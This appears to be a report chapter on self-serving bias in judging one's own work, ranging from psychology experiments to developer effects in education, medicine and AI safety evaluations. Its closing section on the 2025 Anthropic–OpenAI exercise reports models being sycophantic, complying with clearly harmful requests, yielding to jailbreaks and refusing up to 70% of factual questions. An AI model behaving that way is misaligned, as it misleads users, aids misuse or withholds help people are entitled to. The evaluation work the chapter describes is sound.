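Kees van den Bos, in *On the Possibility of Intuitive and Deliberative Processes Working in Parallel*, describes experiments that seem to contradict Valdesolo and DeSteno more directly. He and his colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with an unfair advantage. One of his examples is a student who gets a $500 bonus for a summer job when an equally hard-working colleague gets $250. People under high load were more satisfied with such advantages than people under low load were. Van den Bos concludes that the pleasure of doing well comes first, and that tempering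 it with concern for fairness takes effort.

However, these participants were rating their satisfaction, and people can be delighted with a bonus they know is unfair. They also had no conduct to excuse, because somebody else gave them the advantage. In the formula, E was close to zero, so load could only remove the correction, C. The two results could both be right, because Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants had chosen to leave a stranger with the tedious task and so had more reason to look for excuses.

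Van den Bos also summarises work by Epley and his colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of children and adults during a task that required taking someone else's point of view. Both groups looked first at what made sense from their own position, and the adults were better at correcting themselves. Epley and Caruso infer that people interpret events egocentrically at first and adjust later if they have the time and attention. This is good evidence that people start from their own viewpoint, but doing so doesn't mean they approve of their own actions.

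Van den Bos hypothesizes that intuition and deliberation run at the same time, and that deliberation is easier to disrupt. He acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that the two run in parallel. He mostly treats reflection as a corrective to selfishness, but he allows that it can also increase selfishness, because people who stop to think may remind themselves that their culture expects them to look after their own interests.

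### Does lying take thought?

Experiments on lying for money address the same question using behaviour that researchers can count. They are a less direct test, because a liar knows the true number, while a lenient judge may believe her own rating. But a developer could also report a result as better than it was.

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had people roll a die in private and report the number for money, with either little or ample time to answer. In two experiments with 72 participants each, people cheated more when they were rushed. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people serve themselves automatically, and that they overcome this tendency when they have time and no private justification for cheating.

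The result has not held up. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two preregistered repeats of the second experiment. In the first, with 428 participants, time pressure didn't increase cheating, and the data were 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one. Unlike the original, this repeat tested people in large groups, so the researchers ran a second with 297 people in small groups and again found no increase. *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (2013), Foerster and colleagues' reply to the original paper, had found the opposite effect. People reported more honestly when they answered at once than after a short delay, though the difference disappeared when they did the task a second time.

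Cognitive load seems to make people more honest in at least one experiment. Van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014), in *Limited capacity to lie*, asked 173 people to roll a die three times while remembering either two letters or eight. Participants learned only after the last roll that the first one would determine their pay, which left them little time to prepare a justification. An honest group should average 3.5. People remembering two letters reported an average of 4.24 for the paid roll, and people remembering eight reported 3.60. The two groups didn't differ on the unpaid rolls.

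This supports the view that people need spare mental capacity to favor themselves, though chance probably exaggerated the contrast. Only 9 of the 87 people under high load reported a six, when about 14 or 15 would be expected to roll one. Unless some of them hid their sixes, that group was somewhat unlucky.

Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled 73 studies with 12,711 participants and got results closer to Moore and Loewenstein's view. Pushing people towards intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie hurt only an abstract victim, such as the research budget, but made no clear difference when it hurt a specific person, such as another participant. Köbis and colleagues suggest that an automatic concern for other people cancels out the automatic appeal of the money.

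There are three reasons for caution about this result. The difference between abstract and specific victims fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and only 16 of the studies involved a specific victim. Results also varied widely between studies, even those with abstract victims. Köbis et al. estimate that the effect in 95% of such studies would fall between cutting the odds of lying by more than half and multiplying them by five. Most importantly, 30 of the 73 studies induced intuition by tiring people (depletion), and only seven by distracting them (load). If tired people lie more because they don't care enough to resist, their behavior is weak evidence about whether a distracted person can still make excuses.

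Research on dishonesty also has a credibility problem. In *The truth about lies* (2019), Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour, and journals have since retracted several papers after allegations of data fraud.

Self-concept maintenance, an influential theory that Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008, would explain why lying and leniency might both need thought. According to the theory, people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In the researchers' best-known experiment, people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments stopped overstating how many puzzles they had solved. Many laboratories later repeated this experiment together and couldn't reproduce the effect. Their result is evidence against the idea that moral reminders prevent cheating, but weaker evidence against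 the broader idea that people need to feel honest, since people might need to feel honest and still ignore a reminder.

### What can a load experiment show?

People can't favour themselves if they lose track of whose act they are judging. In the studies of imagined misdeeds, only a few words in each story told participants who had done what, and someone rehearsing the string f594jn8 might skim over them. The students under load in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* said that the string interfered more with their reading. Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants are less likely to have been confused, because they had just chosen the easy task themselves.

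Load can also make people careless. Random carelessness would leave the average gap about the same but scatter the individual scores more widely. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, the scores were less scattered under load than in the control group, so random error doesn't explain the missing gap. But students who stopped paying attention and rated everything about the same would produce a small gap and a small spread.

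When cognitive load shrinks the gap between how people rate their own acts and other people's, researchers should check which ratings moved, because the gap alone doesn't show why it shrank. If load prevents people from excusing themselves, they should rate their own acts more harshly than undistracted people do, and rate other people's acts the same. If both sets of ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, the participants have probably just stopped distinguishing between the acts.

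Cognitive load can only remove a self–other gap if there is one, and Robertson and colleagues' much larger replication of the 2007 experiment found little sign of a general gap even when participants weren't distracted. This makes the 2008 result harder to interpret. That experiment had about 18 people per condition, so the gap that seemed to disappear under load may have been mostly chance.

Despite those doubts, the studies that directly compare how people judge themselves and others lean towards reasoning as a source of leniency. Studies of temptation and satisfaction lean the other way, but they don't measure the same thing.

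### Can people reason their way to a bias without noticing?

If leniency takes deliberation, people may seem to choose it. DeSteno described the justifications in his experiment as guided by the will. Rai and Holyoak (2011) note that people who accuse someone of hypocrisy usually assume that he is dishonest or deceiving himself, and that he knows, or should know, that his standards are inconsistent.

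Load experiments show only that a process needs mental capacity, and people can use mental capacity on processes they never notice. Van 't Veer and colleagues draw a parallel with stereotypes. Earlier research had found that load makes people less likely to think of a stereotype, but more likely to rely on it once they have. Thinking of a stereotype may therefore need mental capacity, even though people don't usually choose to do it.

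People can also reason consciously at every step without knowing what is influencing their reasoning. Moore and Loewenstein cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people ask "Can I believe it?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe it?" about unwelcome ones. An engineer who looks for flaws only in alarming test results could describe each flaw accurately without realizing that she wouldn't have looked for it if the result had been reassuring.

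*The Social Psychology of Ordinary Ethical Failures* (2004), which introduced the journal issue containing Moore and Loewenstein's paper, traces the problem to people's assumption that their motives are objective and fair when researchers can show otherwise. A reviewer's honest account of her reasons and her belief that she is unbiased are therefore poor evidence of fairness, whether her leniency is automatic or reasoned out.

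### What would more time do to a safety reviewer?

A longer review is fairer only if reviewers use the extra time more to correct their judgments than to find excuses. Companies often treat longer reviews as more careful.

Suppose a lab's graders take 6 percentage points off their own model's harm rate in a review of ordinary length, as in the invented cross-rating example. If they start with an automatic leniency of 10 points and deliberation removes 4, doubling their deliberation would reduce the leniency, L, to 2 points. If they start with no automatic leniency and deliberation adds 6 points, doubling it would raise L to 12. This assumes that the effect of deliberation is linear, which can't hold indefinitely because reviewers eventually run out of reasons to excuse the model. Even so, the first hypothesis favors longer deadlines and the second favors shorter ones.

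More time could make a grader's review more accurate but also more lenient toward her own company. With an extra hour, she will probably catch subtle harms in any company's model that she would otherwise have missed. She may also think of more reasons not to count her own company's transcripts as harmful. If she catches more harms than she excuses, her company's reported harm rate will be closer to the truth, but her comparison with a competitor will be more biased.

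Reviewers seldom go back over a reassuring transcript, but they may discuss an alarming one for days. This extra scrutiny should help if deliberation mainly corrects an automatic bias. If reasoning produces the leniency, however, it gives reviewers the most opportunity to find excuses when they most want one.

To find out whether the leniency is automatic or reasoned out, a lab could run a cross-rating exercise with a competitor, randomly give graders either two or twenty minutes per transcript, and calculate L for each time limit. Nobody appears to have done this.

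Self-serving instincts are more dangerous in this job than they were in most of the experiments, because a reviewer at an AI company knows the colleagues whose release she would delay, and the people the model might harm are usually strangers. Similarly, Moore and Loewenstein point out that an auditor considering a negative report knows exactly whom it will hurt, the client's managers and employees, while the investors it would protect are a large and mostly unknown group. If Köbis and colleagues are right about abstract victims, intuition is least likely to keep people honest in situations like these.

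Participants in these experiments had to excuse themselves only once, for something they had just done or imagined. A reviewer may have dismissed the same kind of alarm fifty times, and Moore and Loewenstein argue that repetition turns effortful judgements into automatic ones. They quote an auditor who told American regulators that accounting fraud starts with small adjustments that nobody thinks are really wrong, and that each quarter then has to build on the last. An excuse that took thought at first could become a habit, and the reviewer would then still use it under a tight deadline or while distracted by a second task.

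## Do makers report better results for their own products than outsiders do?

In education, crime prevention and medicine, makers and outsiders have often tested the same kind of product, and sometimes the same product. Researchers can therefore measure the developer effect, the gap between makers' results and independent ones. This is a cruder measure of self-assessment bias than the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others, because a trial's result depends on how researchers designed, ran and published the trial, as well as on how favorably they judged the product.

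### School programmes

Companies that sell educational programmes have good reason to want favourable trials, because struggling American schools must choose programmes backed by rigorous evidence to get federal improvement funds. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) examined trials in the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive of rigorous studies that the US Department of Education maintains. On average, studies that a developer had run or funded reported effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programme.

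The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of the same study. The draft covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programmes, going back to 1984. Wolf counted a study as a developer study if the inventor, the distributor or one of their employees took part, or if the developer hired an outside researcher to do the work. Developer studies reported benefits 70% larger than independent studies did overall, and 80% larger for the 18 programmes that had been tested in both kinds of study.

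Some kinds of trial tend to produce bigger gains no matter who runs them. Personal tutoring usually helps more than a new curriculum for a whole class, younger children improve more than older ones, and small studies report larger effects than big ones. Wolf adjusted for these differences, and the developers' studies still reported larger effects than outsiders' studies.

Wolf and her colleagues conclude that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective than the others. A more effective programme should look better whoever tests it, but the gap remained when the team compared studies of the same programme.

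Comparing results within the same programme makes a better product an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better delivery. A developer may train the teachers better, or run its trial in schools that are already keen.

### Bias or better delivery?

The criminologist Manuel Eisner named these two explanations in 2009. The "high fidelity view" is that developers get better results because they make sure people carry out the programme properly. The "cynical view" is that a conflict of interest biases the developers' analysis. Eisner described four prevention programmes, including one against bullying and one against drug use, that did well in their developers' trials and badly in independent ones.

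Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, reply that Eisner looks for bias in only one direction. An independent evaluator may dislike the people she evaluates, or expect a negative result to get more attention. She may also lean towards reporting success if her funding agency wants it and she hopes for another contract. Sherman and Strang propose a two-tailed test to detect bias for or against a programme, in both developers and independent evaluators.

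One of their examples is an experiment in Kansas City, whose independent evaluators reported in 1974 that police patrols had no effect on crime. Robberies had changed substantially, but with only 15 patrol beats the difference wasn't statistically significant. Almost two decades later, a trial with 110 crime hot spots found that patrols did have an effect. The Kansas City evaluators misled people, but this is weak evidence of bias, since researchers also mistake a non-significant result for no effect when they aren't biased against the programme.

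In Sherman and Strang's other example, their own work on restorative justice conferences, the developers reported worse results than outsiders did. These conferences are meetings about a crime that may bring offenders and victims face to face. Sherman and Strang analysed four trials in Canberra themselves and found an average effect of zero on reconvictions. Independent evaluators analysed eight other trials, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found that conferences reduced reconvictions by 0.19 standard deviations.

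The two averages differ by only about two standard errors, and the trials differed in other ways. Repeated changes in police leadership disrupted the Canberra programme. Offenders there also went to conferences instead of court, whereas the other trials generally added conferences to the usual process.

The developers also influenced the British results. Joanna Shapland's team at Sheffield evaluated those trials independently, but the government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on her draft report. Sherman objected that the draft counted only whether each offender was reconvicted, and suggested counting how often. Shapland added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. Sherman may well have been right about the statistics, but the outsiders' favourable result came from an analysis he had recommended.

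The two views are hard to tell apart because most studies compare a developer who both delivers and analyses a programme with an outsider who does both. Separating them would require studies in which one delivers the programme and the other analyses it.

| Who delivers the programme | Who analyses the results | Expected result on the high fidelity view | Expected result on the cynical view |
|---|---|---|---|
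| Developer | Developer | Good | Good |
| Developer | Outsider | Good | Poor |
| Outsider | Developer | Poor | Good |
| Outsider | Outsider | Poor | Poor |

The British trials fit the second row because Sherman and Strang ran the programme and Shapland analysed it. Their good results favour the high fidelity view, if we accept the analysis as Shapland's own. The Canberra trials belong in the first row, where both views lead us to expect success, but they found none. Nobody appears to have filled all four rows for a single programme.

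Researchers could also measure how well staff delivered each programme, then check whether developers still report better results when delivery is equally good. *In Support of Disciplined Passion* (Olds, 2009), another reply to Eisner, argues that Eisner pays too little attention to how hard it is to deliver a programme well in a new place. Olds has a stake in this, because he spent decades developing and testing a programme in which nurses visit low-income mothers. He cites a review of more than 500 studies in which well-run prevention programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly run ones. A difference that large could account for the whole developer effect in education if programmes were usually well run in developers' studies but not in outsiders'.

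Two of Eisner's four programmes provide conflicting evidence about the high fidelity view. Independent evaluators found that Project ALERT, a drug prevention programme for schools, didn't work overall, but a later analysis found some benefit in groups with conscientious, sociable and confident leaders, which fits that view. Reconnecting Youth, for teenagers at high risk of drug use, increased harmful behaviour in independent trials, and poor delivery can't explain this because the programme did more harm where staff followed it more faithfully.

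Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012), in *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View*, examined 42 studies of police strategies such as concentrating patrols on crime hot spots. Programmes didn't show larger effects when the evaluator was more involved in designing the strategy, monitoring it or fixing problems. Welsh and colleagues take this as evidence against the cynical view, that involved evaluators bias results in the programme's favour. But it counts equally against the high fidelity view, that their involvement makes the programme work better. Perhaps 42 studies were too few to detect either influence. These evaluators also had less to gain from a good result than a company that sells a reading programme, because nobody owns hot-spot policing.

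### Who counts as a developer?

Researchers can disagree about the size of a developer effect even when they study the same programme. Matthew Sanders and his colleagues reviewed trials of Triple P, the parenting programme he developed, and found a modest but significant link between developer involvement and better results. The link was no longer significant after they adjusted for other differences between the trials.

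Wilson, Marryat and Thompson sorted the published trials by whether any author had a known financial interest in Triple P (*Innovation, research integrity, and change*). The median effect on children's behaviour was 0.553 standard deviations in the 34 trials with such an author and 0.000 in the five without one. Sanders and his colleagues had instead decided among themselves which studies the developer had influenced, and had also included many unpublished studies.

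The mean effect of 0.12 comes from only five trials, and one of them found an effect of 0.755, larger than most of the developers' trials found. The titles of the five also suggest that their children had fewer behaviour problems to begin with, and so less room to improve. At least two tested Triple P on families in general or in routine child healthcare, while many of the developers' trials recruited children who already had behaviour problems. Eisner, who set out the cynical view, was also an author on one of the five. That trial found no effect, so he had a result of his own to defend.

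Readers often can't tell from a paper whether its authors stood to gain. Wilson and colleagues describe a check of 134 articles by developers with known financial interests in four such programmes. Disclosures were missing, incomplete or partly misleading in 92 of the articles. A reviewer who relied on the papers alone would count many developers' studies as independent, making the developer effect look smaller than it is.

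### Drug companies' trials

Medicine has much more evidence, because drug companies pay for a large share of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review last updated in 2017, covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%).

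Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them afterwards, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Careless methods therefore don't explain their more favorable results. A company can run a trial well and still choose a comparison that its drug is likely to win, such as a rival drug at too low a dose.

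In 2006, Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the trials that a drug company had sponsored, so the winner often depended on who had paid. This resembles the cross-rating example, where each lab comes out ahead in its own ratings, except that the drug companies weren't grading the same material. Each company ran its own trials and chose its own doses and patients, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone judged leniently.

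Cochrane's comparison of results with conclusions comes closer to measuring bias in judgment, because authors draw a conclusion from results they already have. Across six papers, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. The ratio doesn't show the direction of the mismatches, but sponsored studies also reached more favourable conclusions, so their authors probably tended to overstate their results.

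The clearest sign of leniency comes from reviews of the same drugs. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, an article about publication bias, cites a 2006 study by Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche that compared industry-supported meta-analyses with Cochrane reviews. The two kinds of review estimated similar effects on average, but all seven industry-supported reviews that drew a conclusion recommended the drug without reservation, and none of the Cochrane reviews did. Since the estimates were similar, the difference must lie largely in how the reviewers judged them.

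Seven reviews is a small sample, though, and Gøtzsche, who directed Cochrane's Nordic centre, was assessing his own organization's reviews. A glowing conclusion may also be deliberate marketing by authors who privately have doubts, in which case it is weak evidence of what they believe.

Cochrane found little evidence about harms, which are what AI developers have to judge. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on side effects. Sponsored studies were 37% more likely to do so, but the confidence interval runs from 36% less likely to almost three times as likely. Cochrane describes the harms results of sponsored and other studies as similar and rates this evidence as very low quality. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, had found sponsored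 studies less likely to find harms. The newer version's estimate is too imprecise to confirm or refute that finding.

The link between funding and favourable results also appears in more recent trials. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding. Both figures are probably high partly because doctors cite successes more than failures. Trials with only industry analysts favoured the sponsor slightly more often than the rest (93% against 87%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

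Papers often leave out information a researcher would need to find out why makers report better results. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role in the trial.

### Do people overvalue what they have made?

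Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she thought there was some fraud but that it wasn't widespread. She described developers as people who have worked hard on their products, believe in them and want a study that shows the products at their best. Experiments on the IKEA effect suggest how makers might come to favor their own products even with no money at stake, since people seem to value things more when they have made them.

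Norton, Mochon and Ariely named the IKEA effect in 2012. In one experiment, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box while others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 for their box, and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, participants folded paper frogs and cranes and bid $0.23 for their own work. People who hadn't folded anything bid $0.05 for the same creations and $0.27 for an expert's. The amateurs also expected other people to value their work about as highly as they did.

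The effect seems to depend on finishing the job. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart didn't value it any more than a set they hadn't built. In another experiment, people who had to stop partway through assembling an IKEA box bid $0.59 for it, while those who finished bid $1.46.

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) reported replicating the effect with a different procedure. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found it in children aged five and six but not in younger ones. The original samples were small and the bids were trivial, so the effect's existence is better established than its size.

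Participants in Norton and his colleagues' study would pay extra for paper frogs they had folded themselves, and they expected strangers to value the frogs as highly. People can reasonably value something more because they made it, but they are mistaken to expect strangers to feel the same. A developer who makes that mistake could sincerely expect a trial to succeed, and blame a disappointing result on a fault in the trial.

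Participants in these experiments didn't have to judge whether what they had made was dangerous. An engineer can be proud of a model and still worry about what it might do. Pride also can't explain bias in the studies that developers paid outside researchers to run, because those researchers hadn't built the programme.

### Measures, samples and missing studies

Selection can also make developers' results better than outsiders', even if developers don't judge their own products leniently. A developer could choose a favourable measure, leave out some participants, or never publish disappointing trials.

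The choice of measure is the easiest to isolate, because the same trial can use both an independent test and one from someone with a stake in the result. The pupils, teachers and lessons are then identical, so better delivery can't explain why one test shows a larger gain. In a later study of the What Works Clearinghouse, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin found larger average effects on tests from the programme's developer or the study's authors than on independent tests. The study covered 373 trials with 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, a website that summarised it. Fifty of the trials used both kinds of test in the same subject area. Differences in study quality, delivery or the pupils involved didn't seem to explain the gap.

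Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, found a similar difference across 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests.

The marks on these tests may be correct. If a programme teaches 50 words, a test of those words will show a large gain because the other pupils never studied them, but that gain may be weak evidence that anyone reads better. Wolf and Harbatkin found that the two kinds of test overlapped very little in what they measured. Researchers who didn't develop the programme can also write a test that suits it too well, so the problem can arise without a sales motive.

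Excluding participants can make a programme look beneficial when it has no effect. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that excluded struggling pupils who hadn't finished the programme but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve and a programme has no effect, removing the weakest tenth of pupils from the programme group alone will produce an apparent gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf found a developer's study that dropped some pupils from the programme after randomly assigning them to it. A careful reader can catch this if the paper reports the exclusions, though they are often in the fine print.

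Unpublished trials are harder to detect. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing findings. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation funder that expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished. *A framework for learning from null results* similarly contrasts government-commissioned studies, which are published regardless of their findings, with the wider range of studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, which probably leaves out many failures.

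Developers could produce a gap as large as the one in education just by not publishing their worst results. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.15 standard deviations, and the results of individual trials vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15. Independent researchers who publish everything will report 0.15 on average. A developer that leaves out the worst 40% of its trials will report about 0.25, and one that leaves out the worst half will report about 0.27. Those averages are 1.6 and 1.8 times the true effect, on either side of the ratio Wolf and colleagues found.

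Registering trials publicly before they start would let researchers count those whose results are never published. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened a registry only in 2018, too late for most of the studies in Wolf's sample.

The education data therefore show fairly clearly that the choice of measure matters, and they give some evidence that developers leave out pupils and unfavourable trials. They can't show how much lenient judgement adds, and a standardised reading test gives markers little room to be lenient. Someone judging which answers in an AI model's transcripts are harmful has much more room, so leniency could be a larger part of any developer effect in AI safety than it is in schools. The drug reviews offer some support for this, because their conclusions differed even when their numbers were similar.

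## Where do AI developers' accounts of harm differ from outsiders' accounts?

AI developers' accounts of harm differ from outsiders' mostly in what developers leave out. Researchers have recorded which risks developers mention and scored how much detail they give, but have rarely checked whether developers judge the same harm to be less severe than outsiders do. Two cases come closer to a direct comparison because insiders and outsiders tested the same systems. One involves a sepsis alarm used in hospitals, and the other is the 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

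### Which risks do developers write down?

Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can attach a model card, a page describing what the model does and where it might fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Of these, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections held no substantive information. Nearly all of the empty sections still showed the template's request for details. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk.

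Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and when a model card's risk section is empty, it's often because the developer didn't bother to fill it in. Many developers also adapt an existing model and copy its card. Rao and colleagues suggest that this may be why the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024.

They then compared the risks that developers named with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. Failures of capability or safety, such as bugs and wrong outputs, made up 37% of the developers' risks and 24% of the incidents. Bias and toxic content made up over 44% of the developers' risks and 27% of the incidents. They also included 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which represent researchers' views in the table below.

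| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers rarely mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Researchers also mentioned it too rarely, and their attention to misinformation matched the incidents less closely than developers' did. Most researchers had no model to sell, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Rao and colleagues think both groups struggle to anticipate harms that depend on how other people choose to use a model.

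These figures show gaps in coverage, but they can't show leniency because nobody rated how bad the harms were. The percentages in each list also add up to 100, so a developer who adds ten warnings about bias reduces the share about fraud, even if she is still just as worried about fraud.

The two lists also cover different systems. Most of the models on Hugging Face are language models, while the incidents include deepfake videos and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. Incidents reach the database through news coverage. Much of the developers' list comes from copied model cards, because Rao and colleagues counted every repetition of a risk.

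Developers write mostly about their models' own errors and biases and say little about misuse. This counts somewhat against the idea that their accounts are self-serving, since developers trying to protect their models' reputations would presumably blame users. But a warning such as "don't rely on this for legal advice" also protects the developer if something goes wrong.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) examined which AI risks the world's largest companies acknowledge. A panel of experts had judged general-purpose AI developers to be primarily responsible for risks from AI agents interacting with each other, but only one of the 13 such developers among the top 100 companies acknowledged those risks.

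### How thoroughly do developers report social harms?

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products such as ChatGPT run. They read 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for information on seven subjects:

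- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- privacy
- environmental costs
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Each first-party report and third-party evaluation received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven subjects, and in a regression their odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times greater.

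Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They scored developers' release reports whether or not the reports mentioned bias or privacy, but they found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects. Outsiders who never tested a model for bias therefore had no paper in the sample that could score zero. The gap would probably be smaller if third parties were compared only with developers who had run a test.

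The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, and Reuel and colleagues didn't assess whether the tests were sound. A developer can score 3 by describing a badly designed test in full. A developer who judges its own model leniently wouldn't necessarily score lower, since it could report a flattering result in great detail.

Outsiders can't fill every gap that developers leave. Only 8% of the developers' release reports gave any information on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. To estimate a model's energy use, outsiders similarly need to know how much computing power went into it and where the data centre is.

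Some developers used to report more than they do now. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but described them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported this impact before, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the fall. The trend in bias reporting is less clear. The average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, when the sample included only 11 models.

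Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers, and several were frank about the incentives. One said companies run evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, and that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing.

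Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons. A non-profit developer said it lacked the staff, and others said good methods don't exist for many social harms. Companies do test heavily for toxic content, partly because business customers worry about their reputations. So concern for reputation can lead a company to test more as well as publish less.

A company that hides its energy use because the figure looks bad has judged the figure much as an outsider would. Its silence is evidence of selective reporting and, if anything, against lenient self-assessment, because a lenient company would think the figure was fine and publish it. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' accounts is deliberate.

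Twenty of the later sources came from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'. An independent group could rerun those tests to check whether each developer had exaggerated its lead, but nobody appears to have done so.

### The Epic sepsis model

In an older example from hospitals, outsiders checked a developer's figures for the same system. Epic, which sells patient-record software, built a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported in its documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

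Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the score that triggers an alert would let a hospital trade missed cases against false alarms, but it wouldn't change the AUC.

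Much of the gap more likely arose because the two sides counted different things. Kamran and colleagues studied the model at Michigan again in 2024 and found an AUC of 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late predictions are much less useful, but they are easier to make because doctors may already have ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, and the model can use those orders.

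A developer could therefore report a high figure without misjudging any patient. The choice of measure also matters in trials of school programmes, where developers' own tests show larger gains. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic could have published both figures from the start, but it had little reason to until outsiders published theirs.

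### What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could run its tests. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025).

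Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user in simulated conversations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as helping with a crime or encouraging a delusion. Claude Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. These results suggest that labs don't always rate their own models best.

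The detailed results are less favorable to OpenAI, with Bowman and colleagues grouping o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also ran a second automated tester 50 times on each model, and o3 did no better on it than the Claude 4 models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse, often helping with clearly harmful requests when simply asked directly.

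OpenAI also reported some results that favoured its competitor. The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. They made fewer false claims as a result, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in one test.

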